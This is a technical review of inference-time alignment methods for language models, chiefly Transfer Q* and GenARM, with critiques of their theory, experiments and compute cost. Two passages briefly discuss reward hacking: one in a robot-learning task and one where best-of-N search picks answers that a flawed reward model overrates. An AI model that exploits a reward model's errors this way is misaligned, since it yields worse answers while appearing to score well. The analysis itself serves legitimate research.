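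Even under these assumptions, the first bound is usually too loose to be informative. If a single response is best, ρ* always gives that response, and KL(ρ* ‖ ρ_sft) is minus its log-probability under the SFT model. A log-probability of −50 is ordinary, since a 100-token response has about that value if each token has a probability of about 0.6. With β = 0.1, the first term of the bound is then 5. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the second term lowers the bound by at most 1, because α · h(x) is at most the gain in reward over the baseline. The bound is therefore at least 4, while the gap itself can never exceed 1.

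Transfer Q* calls this "double robustness" because the bound is small if β is small or if the SFT model is already close to ρ*. In this example, β would have to be under 0.02 to bring the first term below 1. A penalty that weak would give the baseline little of the intended protection against errors in its reward model.

The limit on drift is loose too. With β = 0.1, α = 1, rewards up to 1 and responses of 100 tokens, it allows a KL divergence of up to 110. Mudgal and colleagues restricted their comparisons to divergences below 10, because they saw significant signs of overfitting to the reward above that.

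The more useful result is in the proof, which shows that with exact values, the decoding rule never has a lower expected reward than the baseline if it samples the next token. This can fail for the version of the rule in the final paper, which picks the token with the highest score. In the two-token example with α = 2, the first token scores highest but has a reward of only 0.2, while sampling from the baseline earns 0.48 on average.

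### What "without retraining" requires

Transfer Q* changes no weights while it runs, and it can use the same baseline for several target rewards. Chakraborty and colleagues add that some models let outsiders see only the output scores for each token, so outsiders can't fine-tune these models but can still steer their decoding.

Transfer Q* still requires a trained baseline and a trained reward model. In direct transfer, the baseline must already have been trained on the reward that decoding is meant to maximise, so most of the alignment happened in training. Indirect transfer comes closer to giving an existing model a new objective, but it relies on the unstable weights. A user with unusual preferences needs a reward model that reflects them, and building one takes comparisons and a separate training run. That step is unnecessary only when a formula can express the goal, as with the response-length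 reward in one of Mudgal and colleagues' experiments.

The method also needs more access than an ordinary chat service provides. It has to read the baseline's token probabilities and make the baseline continue a partly written response ten times at every position. Indirect transfer also needs the SFT model's probabilities for each ending. To reduce the computing time, Chakraborty and colleagues suggest training a small value model like Mudgal and colleagues' prefix scorer, but this would bring back some of the training that the method was meant to avoid.

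### Replacing the completions

Later methods mostly try to get a useful score for a token without writing out the rest of the response. The closest successor from Huang's group is *GenARM* (ICLR 2025), by Yuancheng Xu, Huang and others. Its reward model has the form of a language model. It assigns a probability π_r to every possible next token, and the reward of a full response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Xu and colleagues train it on ordinary comparisons of full responses with the Bradley–Terry formula. At use, the two models' probabilities are simply combined:

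π(z|s) ∝ π_base(z|s) · π_r(z|s)^(1/β)

If the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the reward model gives them 0.3 and 0.7, and β = 1, the combined probabilities are 0.39 and 0.61. One run of the reward model scores every token in the vocabulary, without generating the rest of the response. The base model can be much larger than the reward model, but both must use the same vocabulary.

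For complete responses, multiplying the base model's probability by exp(reward/β) gives the exact KL-regularised solution. Rescaling the product at each token only approximates it, because the exact rule would also account for the quality of possible continuations. GenARM also requires a specially trained reward model, so it cannot use the ready-made ones that Transfer Q* can. In a doctoral thesis, Rashid likewise concludes that stable reward-guided decoding needs carefully designed token-level reward models.

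*Weak-to-Strong Search*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, gets a similar signal from a pair of existing models. It steers a large frozen model by the difference in log-probability between a small tuned model and its untuned version. This difference can be computed for partial text, and the DPO identity makes it proportional to the small model's implicit reward. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* also optimises an implicit reward and needs no training beyond the standard DPO procedure.

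*Collab* (ICLR 2025), by Chakraborty, Huang and others, addresses the choice of baseline instead. It keeps a pool of models aligned for different purposes and, at each token, switches to the one with the highest estimated long-term value under the target reward. No model's long-term value can exceed Q*, so with exact estimates the highest value in the pool is at least as close to Q* as any single model's. When the estimates are noisy, choosing the highest also favours models whose value has been overestimated.

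Other methods use gradients, which measure how small changes to a model's numerical values would change the reward. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) takes this approach and still compares its method with ARGS, using 25 candidates per token for ARGS. Gradients are awkward to use with text because tokens cannot change by small amounts. SEA, another method in that comparison, can produce tokens that do not fit together, so the base model then refines them into a final response.

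Zhou, Wang and colleagues, in *Q♯*, change the ideal rule itself. They guide the SFT model with the Q-function that is optimal when the KL penalty is part of the objective, whereas Q* ignores the penalty. Summing the KL-regularised solution over all possible endings gives the exact next-token rule:

π(z|s) ∝ π_sft(z|s) · E_sft[exp(r/β)]

The average is over the SFT model's own endings after z, so these endings are enough in principle if the method averages exp(r/β) instead of r. In the Australian example with β = 0.1, the average of exp(r/β) corresponds to a value of 0.91 for "not", well above the 0.6 for "Canberra". Controlled decoding's error there comes as much from averaging r directly as from using the wrong model's endings.

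The drawback is that the exponential average depends heavily on the best endings, which may be rare. Zhou and colleagues therefore learn the Q-function with distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the whole distribution of possible rewards instead of just the mean. A method that samples endings from the SFT model during decoding would miss most of the rare good ones. An aligned baseline produces them more often, which is a better reason to use one than the bound in Theorem 1.

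## What the experiments measured, and what the methods cost

A program acted as the teacher in PARL's experiments, and a reward model and GPT-4 scored the answers for Transfer Q*. Neither paper had human judges evaluate its method.

### Simulated robots, simulated teachers

Chakraborty and colleagues tested A-PARL, the algorithm from the PARL paper, on three simulated robot tasks. In Walker, a two-legged figure must move forward quickly without falling. In Door Open and Button Press, a robot arm must open a door or press a button whose position varies. The appendix describes a fourth task, Cheetah, in which a robot must run as fast as it can, but the main comparison leaves it out. None of the experiments involved a language model.

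Each task has a true reward function, which the simulated teacher uses to compare trajectories. To imitate people, Chakraborty and colleagues used teachers that sometimes make mistakes and that give more weight to the end of a trajectory than to its beginning. The learning algorithm receives only the teacher's choices. The experimenters score the policy by its true reward, so exploiting a fault in the learned reward would not raise its score.

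The experiments compared A-PARL with PEBBLE, a 2021 successor to the original 2017 loop, and PEBBLE+SURF, which also learns from unlabelled trajectories and altered copies of the data. Averaged over five runs with different random seeds, A-PARL did better than both and came close to a policy trained on the true reward. In the best case, it needed 63% fewer samples than a rival. These samples appear to be simulator steps rather than comparisons by the teacher, in which case the figure does not measure a saving in human effort. Five runs are also few for a kind of training whose results vary widely.

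PARL's lead over PEBBLE+SURF depends on the experimenters' decision to limit SURF's augmented data. They did this to make what they considered a fair comparison, but acknowledge that more and better augmented data could improve PEBBLE+SURF significantly.

The PARL paper also looked for reward hacking in Door Open after 500,000 steps. A-PARL's robot opened the door, while PEBBLE's got stuck. This was only one task at an early stage of training, and PEBBLE might have learned to open the door later.

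PARL's central claim is that reward learning should include the data term, which accounts for the reward's effect on future trajectories. The paper has no ablation that removes only this term from A-PARL, which would test the claim directly. A-PARL and the baselines used the same hyperparameters, which rules out some other explanations for A-PARL's lead. However, the experiments used first-order approximations to the gradient, so it is unclear how much of the data term they retained. They also trained the policies with soft actor-critic, which adds an entropy bonus that PARL's formal lower level lacks. The results are evidence that this implementation learned faster than PEBBLE on three tasks, but they don't establish why.

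### Transfer Q* on its own tests

Chakraborty and colleagues tested Transfer Q* in six direct setups, which assume that the baseline model is already aligned with the target reward. The setups used three public preference datasets, UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and Berkeley Nectar. The models that generated the answers dated from 2023 and had about 7 billion parameters, and the smallest reward model had 2 billion. They found that Transfer Q* earned a higher average reward than ARGS, DPO and controlled decoding in all six setups. Its largest lead over controlled decoding was a factor of 1.45.

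That ratio is hard to interpret. The paper's charts subtract the SFT model's average reward from every score and divide by Transfer Q*'s lead over the SFT model, so the SFT model always scores 0 and Transfer Q* always scores 1. On this scale, a factor of 1.45 means that controlled decoding achieved 69% of Transfer Q*'s improvement, but it doesn't show whether that improvement was large. If the ratio uses raw rewards instead, it depends on an arbitrary zero point. A reward of 2.9 is 1.45 times a reward of 2, but if 10 is added to both, the ratio falls to 1.08. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) considers win rates because the numerical value of an expected reward means little in some settings.

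The same reward model guides the decoding and scores the result. A high average score therefore shows that the search found answers that score well under that model, but people may not prefer them.

Chakraborty and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to rate pairs of answers to 300 sampled prompts from 1 to 10 for qualities such as relevance, accuracy and insight. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which Transfer Q* won or tied.

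| Rival | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS on the SFT model | 86.67 | 72.00 | 75.34 |
| DPO | 70.67 | 77.34 | 70.00 |
| ARGS on the DPO model | 68.00 | 71.33 | 74.00 |
| Controlled decoding (approximate) | 66.67 | 65.34 | 67.34 |

Counting ties as successes raises Transfer Q*'s scores, though probably not enough to account for its lead. In the closest comparison, where it scored 65% against controlled decoding, wins and losses would be equal only if 31% of the results were ties. If 6% were ties, Transfer Q* would have won 59% and lost 35%.

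The twelve percentages may each be based on 150 prompts rather than 300. All of them are multiples of 1/150, apart from rounding, which would happen by chance only about once in 4,000 times if each were based on 300 prompts. Sampling error would be about 5 percentage points either way with 300 prompts and nearly 8 with 150.

GPT-4 is not a fully independent judge either, because it supplied the preference labels for UltraFeedback and Nectar, and reward models trained on those datasets had already partly learned its preferences. Transfer Q* also scored highest on HH-RLHF, which has human labels.

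The comparison with controlled decoding has a more serious weakness. Chakraborty and colleagues had no code for controlled decoding, so they built an approximate version without its trained value function. That function may be what makes the method work, since *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) attributes controlled decoding's advantage over ARGS to it. The 65–67% figures in the table therefore come from a comparison with a weakened version of the method.

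ARGS on the DPO model is a better control because both methods then use an aligned model. Transfer Q* won or tied 68–74% of those comparisons, which suggests that looking ahead to the end of a response helps, beyond the benefit of a better starting model.

Transfer Q* also scored better on diversity and coherence on the Nectar prompts. Diversity measures how little a text repeats itself, and coherence measures how close the answer is in meaning to the prompt. Neither measures whether the answer is correct. Chakraborty and colleagues report that both scores were best with 10 candidate tokens and α = 1, but they did not report how reward changed with these settings.

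The paper's sample answers show that a better-rated answer need not be correct, though a few examples cannot establish an error rate. One task was to give the next number in the sequence 2, 6, 14, 30, 62. Each term is double the previous one plus 2, so the answer is 126. Transfer Q* confidently explained that each term is three times the one before, which already fails at the third term. ARGS and the approximate controlled decoding were wrong too. Another task was to classify the personal use of a school laptop as 1 or 0, and Transfer Q* wrote a paragraph of argument without giving the digit. It did better in an example from Chakraborty and colleagues' preprint, where it gave short, correct code for converting 31 to binary.

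### Testing a change of reward

The indirect setups test the more ambitious claim, that Transfer Q* can redirect a baseline model towards a reward it was not trained on. In four synthetic cases, Chakraborty and colleagues made new target rewards by altering a reward model, for instance by setting many of the weights in its last layer to zero. Transfer Q* earned the highest average reward, and the direct version, which does not correct for the mismatch, did poorly. This is some evidence that the reweighting matters, but the paper does not explain how the experiments handled the constant missing from the weights used for reweighting.

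Two more cases used separate reward models as targets. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model guided Zephyr, a baseline tuned on UltraFeedback, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model guided a Pythia baseline. Transfer Q* again had the highest average reward. These cases have no GPT-4 ratings, so the only evidence for indirect transfer is the rewards that the method was maximising.

The first of these cases also appears as the fifth direct setup, with the same dataset, SFT model and baseline, and the same type of Gemma reward model. The paper thus treats the same baseline as already aligned with the target reward in the direct test and as needing correction in the other. A DPO baseline matches a given reward model only to the extent that both learned the same preferences, so the direct setups only approximate the alignment that the theory assumes.

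### The cost of one answer

Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that Transfer Q* takes more time than ARGS. They report using two Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics cards but don't give running times, which the NeurIPS checklist asks for.

The following estimate is this report's own, calculated from the algorithm as written. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and the method tries 10 candidates at each position. Each candidate for the first token needs a 99-token completion, each candidate for the second needs 98, and so on down to zero. These lengths add up to 4,950, so 10 candidates per position require 49,500 tokens of completions. Best-of-N could generate 495 complete answers with the same number of tokens.

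Waiting time differs even more. With enough hardware, Best-of-N can generate its 495 answers in parallel, in the time one answer takes. Transfer Q* can generate the 10 endings for one position in parallel, but it has to finish and score them before moving to the next. It therefore needs about 4,950 generation steps in sequence, compared with 100 for Best-of-N.

Transfer Q* avoids the one-time computation of retraining but adds computation to every answer. One pass of DPO over 60,000 pairs of 300-token answers processes 36 million tokens. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating one, and the frozen reference model adds another pass, so the total is roughly equivalent to generating 144 million tokens. Transfer Q* would use that much computation after about 2,900 answers. For a reward that one person uses a few hundred times, it could still take less computation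 than retraining. For a widely used model it would take more, which undercuts the paper's suggestion that avoiding retraining could reduce AI's environmental footprint.

### A rerun with the opposite result

In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) compared their own method with Transfer Q*. Huang co-authored both papers, so this is not an independent replication, but her group would have had no obvious reason to make Transfer Q* look bad. The test used 300 HH-RLHF prompts, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and GPT-4 as judge. It also included CARDS, which builds an answer from short segments chosen by a reward model.

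| Method | Wins against DPO | Ties | Losses | Seconds for 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24% | 5% | 71% | 7.7 |
| Transfer Q* | 31% | 5% | 64% | 130.5 |
| CARDS | 38% | 8% | 54% | 87.1 |
| GenARM | 48% | 7% | 45% | 7.3 |

In the original experiments, Transfer Q* won or tied 77% of its comparisons with DPO on this dataset, but in these experiments it won or tied only 36%. Against GenARM, it won 28% of comparisons and lost 66%, and it took about 18 times as long as GenARM.

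The choice of baseline model might explain part of the reversal. The main text of *GenARM* gives the SFT model as the starting point for GenARM and ARGS but does not specify one for Transfer Q*. If Transfer Q* also started from the SFT model, the test left out the aligned baseline that distinguishes Transfer Q* from earlier methods.

Another possible cause is that the reward model often scores unfinished text, as in ARGS. According to Xu and colleagues, Transfer Q* saves time by generating only 20 new tokens per candidate instead of completing the response. If the original experiments used the same limit, they did not test the algorithm as published.

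The shortcut also makes the measured time shorter than the full method would take. For a 128-token answer, the shortcut generates about 25,600 tokens of completions, while full endings would take about 81,000. At the same speed, that would raise the time from 130 seconds to nearly seven minutes. The Transfer Q* paper, however, gives its limits as 128 tokens for the prompt and 2,048 for the answer. Xu and colleagues, who followed the same ARGS procedure, give 2,048 for the prompt and 128 for the answer. Their order is more plausible, because a 2,048-token answer with full endings would require generating about 21 million tokens.

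GenARM's other results are relevant to Huang's hope of adapting models too large for her group to train. GenARM used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide Tulu 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 805 prompts, and it beat best-of-16 at every size. At 70 billion parameters, it recovered more than 70% of the improvement from DPO training. In a separate test, it let users change the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness at decoding time, and did about as well as a reinforcement learning method that had to retrain the model for each balance.

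Rashid and colleagues had a similar result with FaRMA, which also trains a reward model to guide generation efficiently. It had the highest average reward of the reward-guided methods they compared on summarisation and dialogue, and it took less time. Its rewards were also competitive with DPO's. The samples were small, at 100 summaries and 50 dialogues.

The evidence for choosing among several baselines is more like the evidence for Transfer Q*. *Collab* (2025), which switches between aligned models as it generates text, measures average reward, GPT-4 win rate, coherence and diversity. In its ablations, a more diverse pool of models worked better. That supports switching, but average reward is a weak measure here too, because the target reward is also used to choose which model writes next.

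### Would whole answers be a better use of the computation?

Transfer Q*'s opening chart uses best-of-N as the "oracle" that other methods should approach, and Chakraborty and colleagues describe their method as narrowing the gap to it. But anyone can run best-of-N, so the natural comparison would give it the same aligned baseline and amount of computation as Transfer Q*. Neither their tests nor the GenARM rerun included this comparison.

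Best-of-N might not win by human standards, because a larger search also finds more of the reward model's mistakes. If one answer in 200 is nonsense that the reward model scores above every good answer, the chance of drawing such an answer, and therefore choosing it, is about 8% with 16 samples and 92% with 495. The average reward then rises as the answers get worse, which is reward hacking without any training. Transfer Q* is vulnerable to the same problem, since it scores 1,000 endings for a 100-token answer, though a larger α limits how strongly a mistaken score can affect the next token.

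Recent theory separates the true reward from the learned one. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), by Audrey Huang and colleagues, measures how far a method's answers fall short in true reward when the reward model has a given amount of error. Its lower bounds show that a method can succeed only if the base model already gives good answers enough probability, a condition called coverage. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) gives an upper bound on the same shortfall for methods that sample a limited number of answers and reweight them. Transfer Q*'s theorem has no term for errors in the reward model, because it measures success by the learned reward. The method is also limited by coverage, since it can choose only from the baseline's 10 candidate tokens.

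Experiments on best-of-N gave conflicting results. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) tested it on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and concluded that it was not effective for real-world alignment problems. Its own method, QAlign, which samples answers in proportion to a reward-adjusted probability instead of taking the top scorer, kept improving with more computation. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, best-of-N with a calibrated safety penalty achieved the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave a Llama model's weights unchanged. It was also more helpful than SafeDPO, a fine-tuning method, when reward models did the scoring, but the fine-tuned models did better than the decoding methods when a GPT model did the scoring.
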